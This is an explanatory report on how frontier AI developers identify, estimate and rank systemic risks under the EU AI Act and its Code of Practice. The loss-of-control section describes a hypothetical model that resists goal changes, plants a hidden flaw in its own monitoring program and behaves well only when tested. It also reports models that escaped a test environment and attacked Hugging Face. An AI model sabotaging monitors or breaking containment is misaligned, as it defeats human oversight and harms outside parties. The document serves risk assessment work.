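# Assessing and prioritising systemic risks from frontier AI models: identification, likelihood, impact, ranking and residual risk

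## What a systemic risk assessment is and how its stages fit together

In a systemic risk assessment, the developer of a highly capable AI model identifies the large-scale harms the model could cause, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. These assessments cover general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. One example would be a cyberattack, planned with a model's help, that shuts down hospitals across a country.

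The EU's 2024 AI Act makes systemic risk assessment a legal duty. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by expert groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, sets out how developers can meet it. Its Safety and Security chapter of July 2025 ("the Code") gives the stages of an assessment in order but is much less specific about technique. Developers who sign it promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of modelling and estimating risk, but choose the methods themselves. Many of the available methods come from older fields such as nuclear safety, as does the most useful definition of risk.

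### Risk as a set of scenarios

Article 3(2) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. This leaves open how to combine the two, though engineers often multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a teaching text, gives the common definition of risk as the probability of an unwanted event times its consequences, which produces a result in a unit such as euros per year.

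Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, found that version misleading. Both worked on the safety of nuclear power, and they treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. The risk is the whole list:

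R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Multiplying probability by damage hides the difference between a rare, very large loss and a steady, smaller one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst lists three mutually exclusive outcomes of AI-assisted cyberattacks over one year: a 10% chance of losing €1 million, a 2% chance of losing €50 million and a 0.1% chance of losing €2 billion. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives an expected loss of €3.1 million. A certain loss of €3.1 million every year has the same expected value but calls for different preparations. Kaplan and Garrick instead sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one upwards. Here that gives 0.1% for a loss of at least €2 billion, 2.1% for at least €50 million and 12.1% for at least €1 million. These points trace a "risk curve", which Kaplan and Garrick treat as the risk itself.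 Since analysts are usually unsure of the frequencies too, the fuller version is a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence.

They also distinguished two ideas that people often call "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as turbine failures per year of operation. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief given the evidence, so analysts can and should use probabilities when data are lacking. This matters for AI because several of the harms at issue have never happened. Using probabilities does not make the estimates accurate, though, and an analyst with little evidence should end up with widely spread probability curves.

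A hazard is different from a risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Similarly, a model's high score on a test of virology knowledge is evidence of a hazard. To assess the risk, the analyst needs to know who would use the knowledge, what else they would need and what obstacles they would face.

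A list of scenarios can leave out ones nobody thought of, as critics said of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category N+1, "other", whose probability the analyst estimates from the fact that no such event has yet occurred. After many years of running similar plants, that fact is some evidence that such events are rare. It is weaker evidence for a new AI model, which has no operating record of its own and may differ from its predecessors in ways that affect the risk.

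### When a risk is systemic, and who must assess it

Article 3(65) of the Act limits systemic risks to those that meet three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and their users. The risk of a model giving one customer bad tax advice does not meet this definition.

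The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the duties of providers of models with systemic risk. "Provider" is the Act's term and includes a developer who places a model on the market. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Their legal basis is Article 55(1), which the Code cites for identification, analysis and acceptance. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives this threshold after the amendments of July 2026.

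The duty applies to the model. Under the Act, a chatbot, coding assistant or customer-service tool is an "AI system", and a company that builds one on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider". One model may underlie thousands of such products, so its developer cannot assess them one by one, but it cannot ignore them either. Samwald and colleagues call for assessments to include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect what the model can do. For example, a model poses different risks when it has a web browser and a command line than when it can only write text.

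"The model" also refers to more than one version. In the Code's glossary, the term generally includes the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. An assessment that covered only the public release would therefore be incomplete.

### The stages in order

The eight stages below follow the Code's order, except for ranking, which has no measure of its own.

| Stage | What the developer does | Place in the Code |
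|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the systemic risks the model could pose | Commitment 2, Measure 2.1 |
| Build scenarios | Describes how each risk could turn into harm | Commitment 2, Measure 2.2 |
| Gather evidence | Collects outside information, tests the model, monitors its use | Measures 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5 |
| Estimate likelihood and impact | Models the pathways to harm, then estimates probability and severity | Measures 3.3 and 3.4 |
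| Rank | Decides which risks need attention first | None |
| Compare with acceptance criteria | Judges each risk, and the overall risk, against rules fixed in advance | Measure 4.1 |
| Add safeguards | Holds back or restricts the model and strengthens protections if a risk is unacceptable | Measure 4.2, Commitments 5 and 6 |
| Reassess | Repeats the process with the safeguards in place | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 |

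In the identification stage, the developer compiles its own list of risks from five broad types, ranging from risks to public health to risks to society as a whole. It adds four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk on the combined list. The Code requires an "appropriate" number and level of detail, and leaves the developer to judge what that means.

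In the analysis stage, the developer addresses Kaplan and Garrick's second and third questions. Measure 3.1 covers information that does not depend on the particular model, such as incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. Measure 3.2 covers tests of the model itself, including open-ended testing meant to find unanticipated behaviour. Under Measure 3.3, the developer builds on the scenarios to specify the pathways by which the risk could materialise. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in a format that may range from a single word such as "moderate" to a full probability distribution.

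Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, although it belongs to a sequence that has to be complete before release. This is possible because the stages overlap. A developer releasing a new model draws on what it has learned from earlier and similar models, and evidence from the new model's users informs the next assessment.

In the next stage, acceptance, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must apply criteria it wrote down beforehand, usually as risk tiers (measurable levels of capability or risk that require specified safeguards), and include a safety margin. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat identification, analysis and acceptance.

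Returning to identification is worthwhile even when the only change is an extra filter, because safeguards can have side effects. The Code's example is training on samples of undesirable behaviour, which may make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot. A developer that only lowered its old risk estimate to reflect the new safeguard would miss this effect.

### Each risk and the overall risk

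Under Measure 4.1, the developer must determine whether each identified risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable. Because each risk is judged on its own, a very low risk of manipulation cannot make up for an unacceptable risk of biological attack. The developer must also judge the overall risk because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For example, if four independent catastrophes each had a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one happening would be about 3.9%.

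Under the Code, the developer decides how to derive the overall risk from the separate ones, but has to describe and justify its approach. There is no formula for adding or ranking risks of different kinds. Ranking is still worth doing because time and expert attention are limited and the Code requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk. The proper use of a ranking is to decide which risks to examine more closely, since even the lowest-ranked risk can fail its own acceptance test.

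Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to part of this scheme, because they held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no safer or cheaper option offers the same benefits. Measure 4.1 does not explicitly provide for weighing benefits or alternatives. A developer could consider them when justifying its criteria, but it could also satisfy the measure with capability tiers alone.

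### Baseline, added and residual risk

Many of these harms were possible before general-purpose AI existed. Criminals, for example, attacked hospitals' computers without language models and would continue to do so if there were none. Baseline risk is the risk when no AI model is used. Added risk is the risk with the model minus that baseline. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

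Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly probability of a certain attack is 1.0% without any model, 1.6% with a model that has no safeguards, and 1.1% with the same model and its safeguards. The added risk is 0.6 percentage points before safeguards and 0.1 points after them. The residual risk is 1.1%. One developer could report this situation as "0.1%" and another as "1.1%", so an estimate is of little use until the reader knows which quantity it measures.

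The Act's definition leans towards added risk, since a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of advanced models. The Code's descriptions of weapons and cyber risks do too, because they include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, which only makes sense as a comparison. Measure 7.3 covers the effect of safeguards by requiring developers to report how the risks with safeguards in place compare with the risks when the model's capabilities are drawn out as fully as possible.

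Finding that a new model is no worse than its predecessor does not show whether the combined increase in risk is acceptable if the older model had already raised the risk well above the baseline. The Code allows some relief for a "similarly safe or safer model", but the older model must meet its own conditions, including that there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

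### When a full assessment is due

A developer must complete the full process at least once before it places a model on the EU market. Market placement can be less visible than a public launch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply to models built into AI systems and to models that a company uses for internal processes essential to a product or service it offers to others.

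After release, the developer must do a new full assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptability has been materially weakened. Samwald and colleagues give examples: further training or new tools have changed what the model can do, people are using it in a materially different way, a serious incident or near miss has occurred, or better tests suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. Its most capable models also need an update every six months unless, for instance, the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

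Between these points, lighter tests such as automated benchmarks are enough. The developer decides in advance what will trigger them, based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or breadth of access. For example, a company might run a standard set of hacking tasks each time training compute doubles. These tests need not meet the Code's full standards for model evaluation, but a worrying result obliges the developer to look more closely or begin a full assessment. The developer can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

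The developer chooses the triggers, which is the weak point. It has to justify them in its Safety and Security Framework, the standing document that describes how it manages systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy. The developer also writes a Model Report for each model, with the results of the assessment and the reasons for proceeding.

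### The Code's legal standing

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the same obligations and show by other means that it does. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirm the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not immunity, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. As of September 2026, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not listed.

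The Commission's powers to enforce the rules against model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the AI Office sent on 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

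The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. That part bears directly on the quality of assessments. Under the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient for larger companies, the executive responsible for conducting risk assessments must not also run research or product development. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

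## Identifying risks: causal analysis, threat models and scenarios

Under Measure 2.1, a developer's list of systemic risks combines the four that every signatory must assess with any others it finds through an open-ended search for large-scale harms its own model could cause. Omissions are hard to correct later because nobody estimates the likelihood of a harm that isn't on the list.

### The open search and the four mandatory risks

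The open search starts from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1. Samwald and colleagues list many examples that the developer must draw on, including risks familiar from other industries, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, and less familiar ones, such as harm to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. The developer also considers past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office. Under the Code's recitals, the developer should also extrapolate current trends in adoption and research, so that a shortage of data about a risk does not keep it off the list.

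The developer then examines the nature of each candidate risk. To count as systemic, a risk must meet the three conditions of the legal definition. Appendix 1.2 adds six characteristics that strengthen the case. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or reach, materialise faster than anyone can respond, or set off other risks. It may also cause changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. The Code does not weight these characteristics or set a minimum number, so two careful developers could draw up different lists for similar models.

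Appendix 1.3 covers the possible sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances and context are what its surroundings allow, including its tools, the number of its users and how closely people supervise it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances and context less systematically. This gap matters because the risk depends heavily on a model's tools.

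The four mandatory risks in Appendix 1.4 have fuller definitions:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon easier to design or acquire, or by making it more destructive.
- **Loss of control** means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Finding software flaws automatically and running many attacks at once are two of the ways a model might contribute.
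- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A developer has to define measurable tiers for these four mandatory risks. For the risks it identifies itself, it may use another kind of acceptance criterion if measurable tiers are unsuitable.

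In practice, the mandatory list may largely determine which risks a company identifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company meets the Code and a Californian law, describes a broad process of internal research and outside consultation, but then lists the same four systemic risks as the mandatory list. Its description of that process names no risks that the company considered and rejected, so an outsider cannot tell how far the company looked beyond those four.

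### From a threat model to scenarios

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, to whom, by what means and with what help from the AI model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies the term mainly to cases where an adversary intends harm. Developers often use it more loosely. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, calls for a threat model of AI self-improvement, where there may be no attacker. The Code uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

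"Criminals could use a model to attack hospitals" is the beginning of a threat model, but it is too vague for anyone to estimate its likelihood. An analyst turns it into a scenario by specifying who the criminals are, which hospital systems they attack, how they get in, what the model does for them at each step and what happens to the patients. Changing any of these details gives another scenario, so the number of possible scenarios grows very quickly.

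Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer a way of keeping that number under control. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and developed the method mainly on cyberattacks. They begin with three lists, taken where possible from existing classifications:

- **Actors** come from a scale by the research institute RAND. It has five levels, from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.
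- **Targets** come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as finance, healthcare and transport.
- **Vectors**, or types of attack, come from an earlier study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

Crossing the lists gives 560 combinations, far too many to model one by one. Murray and colleagues first narrow them down by favouring kinds of attack that have been common and dropping implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, which they rarely do. They then pick the remaining scenarios that best show how AI helps attackers. It may give them skills they lacked, let them do more of what they already do, such as sending deceptive emails to thousands of people at once, or make possible attacks that were out of reach before. Cybersecurity experts check the choices along the way.

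The method is meant to support a decision on whether to develop or release a model, so the surviving scenarios have to represent a large part of the total risk. It is difficult to say how large a part they represent, because nobody has estimated the risk in the discarded combinations. But the method does leave a record, so a critic can use the three lists to find a discarded combination and ask why it was dropped. That is much harder with a handful of scenarios that came out of a meeting.

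### Working backwards and forwards

Each surviving scenario needs a sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. Engineers have two standard ways of finding one.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the unwanted event is a smoke alarm staying silent during a fire. The alarm runs on mains electricity, with a backup battery. It will stay silent if its sensor is broken *or* if it has no power, and it will have no power only if the mains supply fails *and* the battery is flat. The tree shows which failures can cause the event alone and which can cause it only in combination.

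An event tree starts with a first event and works forwards to its possible outcomes, which can differ greatly in severity. For example, a pan of oil might catch fire. If the cook covers it with a lid, only the pan is ruined. If the cook doesn't cover it but the smoke alarm sounds, the family gets out and loses the kitchen. If the alarm doesn't sound either, people may die. The two trees fit together because the silent alarm is one branch of the event tree and the top of the fault tree.

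In the hospital example, a fault tree might start from a week without working computers, which requires attackers to get into the network, spread through it and disable the backups. They could get in with a stolen password, through an unpatched flaw or by deceiving an employee. A safeguard that stops a model from writing deceptive emails blocks only the last of these routes, whereas reliable backups would prevent the outage however the attackers got in. An event tree might start instead with a model finding an unknown flaw in widely used hospital software. Tracing the consequences forwards could reveal harms that were not on the original list, for instance if pharmacies run the same software.

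Murray and colleagues use a process close to a fault tree. They split a scenario into smaller steps until an expert could estimate each one, and they leave out any step that the attack doesn't strictly need. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attackers down a different path. This makes the later arithmetic manageable, but it loses the branching that event trees capture, such as when attackers who fail to steal a password buy one instead.

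Dividing a scenario into small steps makes it easier to think about, shows where a safeguard would do most good, and lets developers match steps to particular tests of the model. But it can also make the estimate less accurate. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such attacks, including methods that nobody wrote down. If the analyst asks about four specific steps instead, the estimate leaves out any other route. The experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could actually take place. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when the choice of sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes. They expect this to happen typically where data exist on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

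### Starting from the model

Crossing actors with targets starts from the attacker, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapted probabilistic risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power, start from the AI model. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the analyst systematically searches the model's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances for hazards. The analyst then uses fault trees and event trees to trace how a hazard could lead to harm, allowing for factors such as deliberate exploitation that could carry it further, and afterwards assigns broad bands of likelihood and severity.

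This search can find harms that no list of attackers would suggest, including accidents. Its weakness is that it produces many scenarios, and Murray and colleagues call the choice among them "potentially overwhelming". Their concern is reasonable, because a general-purpose model has many capabilities and each may matter in several settings. However, they are describing a rival to their own method, which avoids the problem partly by discarding most of its combinations before anyone examines them closely.

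Chin (2025), again as summarised by Murray and colleagues, maps the pathways qualitatively. He describes each catastrophic risk along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and reach, and then sets out the steps from the first hazard to the final harm. These pathways help explain how something could go wrong and where to intervene. The main difference from SaferAI's method is that the steps do not have to be measurable. This makes Chin's approach better suited to harms that scientists cannot yet quantify, but less useful for deciding whether a risk has become too large.

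The three approaches complement each other. Murray and colleagues' lists work best where attackers are well documented, as in cybercrime. A search that starts from the model's own features is more likely to find new risks, and assessors could then prune its results in the same way.

### When there is no attacker

In a misuse scenario, the analyst can ask what a criminal group wants, what it can afford and what it has done before. In a loss-of-control scenario, the analyst examines the model's propensities in place of motive, and its tools and permissions in place of money and skill. The obstacles also differ. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials and laboratory experience, while a model that acts against its developer's wishes mostly faces the developer's own controls, such as sealed test environments, monitoring and the ability to switch it off.

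In one hypothetical scenario, a company uses a model to maintain its internal software, including the program that monitors the model. Training has left the model with a tendency to resist changes to its goals. During an ordinary repair, it adds a subtle flaw to the monitoring program, and the engineer who reviews the change misses it. Later versions of the model operate for weeks without effective supervision. The developer can investigate each step by asking whether the model has this tendency, whether it can hide a flaw from an expert, and whether it should have had access to the monitoring program. The answers may still mislead, because a model that can tell it is being evaluated, a capability listed in Appendix 1.3, might behave well only when tested.

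Loss of control also has no ordinary baseline. For misuse, the record of earlier attacks helps analysts judge how much risk a model adds. But nobody could lose control of a model before it existed, so, taken literally, the baseline risk is zero and all of the risk is added. Analysts therefore have no historical rates on which to base their estimates.

The closest thing to a real example is a case from July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. Some observers called it the first real-world loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disagreed, arguing that talk of "rogue" AI mistakes a faulty reward function for autonomy,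 on a task the models had been directed to do and given the access to carry out (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests for the test.

Khlaaf may well be right about the cause, which matters for choosing safeguards because a badly sealed test environment and a badly trained model need different repairs. It is less clear that her explanation takes the case out of the category, since the Code's definition includes losing the ability to direct a model reliably, and OpenAI had not directed its models to attack another company. Either way, the sequence belongs in a developer's scenarios. A model has a task, the test environment prevents it from getting a higher score, and an outside company is harmed as a result. A grid of attackers ranging from hobbyists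 to states would have missed this sequence because it doesn't list the model itself as an actor. The Code's security rules do include the model, since they define insider threats to cover AI models as well as disgruntled employees.

### Harms that nobody thought of

Pruning scenarios by historical precedent is reasonable for common crimes but risky for everything else, because it can exclude attacks that have never happened, and some of the worst harms would be the first of their kind. The record is also skewed, since many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and so, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, may contain the most publicised events instead of the most probable or most severe. Murray and colleagues try to correct for this by deliberately including some novel scenarios. However, someone has to think of those scenarios first, and the paper gives no rule for how many are enough.

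Slow harms are also easy to miss. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Yet the Code lists economic security among the examples developers should draw on in the open search. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many of its harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products.

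No developer can show that its list of risks is complete. Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios leaves room for the unexpected in an estimate, but doesn't identify anything specific to prepare for. Koessler and Schuett (2023), whose work Ziosi and colleagues summarise, recommend published catalogues of AI risks to reduce blind spots, but warn that catalogues with little evidence behind them can give a misleading sense of completeness. Structured brainstorming can identify risks beyond those in a catalogue. In a hazard and operability study, a method for examining industrial processes, a team takes each part of the process and asks what would happen with "no", "more" or "less" of it. For an AI model, the team might ask what would happen with no human reviewer, or with a thousand times more copies running at once. However, such methods were designed for systems with clear boundaries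 and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose models lack.

The Code's main response is to have developers keep searching for risks during the analysis. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions, looking for unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. This is the most direct way to find risks that the developer failed to imagine. However, it can reveal only what the model does in the settings that testers create, and it provides little information about what criminals are planning or how a hospital would cope with an attack.

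Outside review brings in people with different assumptions. Measure 3.1 lists methods such as expert panels and consultations with the public, including vulnerable groups. Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Any scenario they discover comes too late for the original release decision, but the developer must take it into account afterwards.

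These replies make omissions less likely but do not rule them out. A regulator can check how the developer searched for risks, because the developer must describe its identification process in the Model Report. A description that names the lists used, the scenarios rejected and the reasons for rejecting them is more useful than an assurance that the company considered all relevant risks.

### Choosing which risks to track

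Developers also filter the risks they have found, because tracking a risk closely takes a lot of work. Someone has to maintain a threat model, build tests and prepare safeguards for each one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the five criteria below, and a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets all of them. The last column gives the kind of risk that each criterion could filter out.

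| Criterion | What must be true | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Harms whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Risks that are hard to test for |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Serious harms below that level |
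| Net new | The outcome was not possible at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with tools from about 2021 | Harms that older tools already allow |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it | Gradual harms that society could still correct |

Three areas met the criteria in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others into "Research Categories", where it continues to develop threat models and tests. These include nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

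Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts, with some praising the clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi was not convinced by the case for removing persuasion. He accepted that persuasive AI calls for a society-wide response, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The earlier version of the framework had described its highest level of concern as content that could persuade almost anyone to act.

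The criteria have practical advantages. Fixing the comparison at about 2021 prevents the baseline from rising as each new model becomes the standard for the next. Measurability is harder to defend as a condition for tracking a risk. A company needs some measurement to know when a safeguard is due, but a risk that nobody can measure may be just as large as a measurable one. The research categories reduce this problem for the risks they include, but persuasion was not included.

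Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The framework's existing thresholds still applied in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the highest level for cybersecurity.

A company's own criteria cannot remove a risk from the Code's mandatory list, so OpenAI's framework for legal compliance covers both manipulation and nuclear threats. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It sets out none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In the published text, OpenAI's method is least developed for manipulation, which its own criteria screened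 out, though it may have told the AI Office more than it has published.

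## Evidence on likelihood from past events and monitored use

Once a developer has its scenarios, it has to estimate how likely each one is. It usually starts with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. For misuse, the rate from before capable AI models existed also serves as the baseline.

### Choosing the reference class

To calculate a base rate, the analyst has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 2,000 hospitals and that cyberattacks shut down 20 of them for at least a week over ten years. The same history gives several answers:

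| Reference class | Record | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals, ten years | 20 shutdowns in 20,000 hospital-years | 0.1% per hospital per year |
| All hospitals, last two years | 10 shutdowns in 4,000 hospital-years | 0.25% per hospital per year |
| The 200 hospitals with outdated software, ten years | 8 shutdowns in 2,000 hospital-years | 0.4% per hospital per year |
| The country as a whole, ten years | 20 shutdowns in 10 years | 2 per year, or about an 86% chance of at least one |

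The last row measures something different from the others, so an estimate has to state whether it applies to one hospital or to the whole country. The first three rows measure the same thing and still differ by a factor of four. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer events, so chance affects its rate more. Recent years reflect today's defences, but criminals may already have used AI in some of those attacks, so the rate is not a reliable baseline for the risk without AI. No general rule determines which class to use, so it is sensible to calculate the rate for several defensible classes and include the range in the estimate.

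### When nothing has happened yet

For a scenario with no recorded cases, an analyst can calculate how much the clean record is worth as evidence. If the yearly probability of an event is p, stays constant and is independent from year to year, the chance of 30 years without one is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest value of p that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

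(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty years without an event are compatible with a yearly probability of up to about 10%. The "rule of three" gives this upper limit by dividing three by the number of years without an event. The limit falls slowly, and an analyst would need about 300 such years to support a limit of 1% and about 3,000 to support 0.1%.

The 10% is an upper limit rather than a best guess, since the same record is also consistent with a probability of one in a million. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. Here the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. The rule assumes that, before looking at the record, the analyst thought every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely. With so few data, the estimate depends largely on that starting assumption, which hardly anyone holds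 about, for example, an engineered pandemic.

The relevant record for AI is much shorter than 30 years. If models of a certain capability have been available for two years without a catastrophe, the same calculation allows a yearly probability of up to 78%, so the lack of a catastrophe provides almost no information about how likely one is.

Counting uses instead of years can help when any single use could cause harm. A million harmless conversations put an upper limit of about three in a million on the probability of harm per conversation. At that limit, a model that has a billion conversations a year could still cause about 3,000 harms a year. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are alike, and a million requests for recipes are little evidence of what would happen if a terrorist asked for help.

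### Where attackers have used AI

There is much more evidence on cyberattacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Its sources include the activity of known hacking groups from more than 20 countries on Gemini, Google's own model. The researchers sorted examples of these attempts by the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a standard description of how an attack unfolds, and found AI use throughout.

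They then asked which stages would matter most if AI made them cheaper. They chose 13 damaging attacks after a first search through records of real breaches, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. They left out attacks before 2010 because defences have changed since then. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the days of work and the money a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI tools. At least two experts looked at each attack. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total estimated resources.

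| Stage | Example of attempted AI use | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching a target's staff and computer systems | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Adding encryption to malicious code | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Researching flaws in a remote-access protocol | 4 | 9.8% |
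| Installation | Installing an email plug-in unnoticed | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Writing code to read a computer's logs remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents in large collections | 5 | 17.6% |

On these averages, halving the cost of weaponisation would cut the cost of an attack by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%. The sample is so small that one case can change the figures. Excluding the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 lowers the final stage's share from 17.6% to 11%.

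This evidence helps a developer decide which steps of a scenario to examine, but it doesn't show how often the scenario would occur. The 12,000 cases are attempts to use AI that Google knew about, so they exclude undetected attackers and don't show how many attacks were completed. Some of the uses, such as looking up published software flaws, need only a search engine. The cost shares rest on the experts' judgement of 13 well-known attacks. Attacks that fail early rarely become well known, so the survey may understate the obstacles that stop most attackers. To estimate a probability, a developer would also need to know how many more people would attack if attacks became cheaper.

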